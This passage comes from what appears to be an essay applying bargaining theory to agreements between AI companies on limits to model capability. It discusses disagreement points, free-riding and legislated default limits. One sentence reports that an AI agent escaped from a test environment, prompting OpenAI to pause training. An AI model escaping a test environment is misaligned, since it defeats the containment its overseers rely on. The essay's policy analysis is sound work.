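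The disagreement point is just as hard to identify. Without a deal, the companies might race ahead, but each has also held back on its own. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training too. If cautious companies would stop without a deal while others continued, a cautious company would have the most to lose from failed talks, so the Nash solution would give it worse terms and favor a less scrupulous company that was expected to continue.

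Constantin points out that OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen if a company broke the rules. Kaplan describes limits that each company could adopt on its own. A company could then drop its limit and still benefit from the safety that other companies' limits provide, like a region that stays out of a climate agreement.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation as well as voluntary steps. Legislation could impose a limit that applies if companies fail to agree. The companies would then replace that limit only with something they all preferred, just as the two regions would keep the regulator's default of *t* = 0.3. Voters and their representatives could influence the result without taking part in the companies' negotiations, and the legislature, rather than the negotiators,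 would choose the weights.
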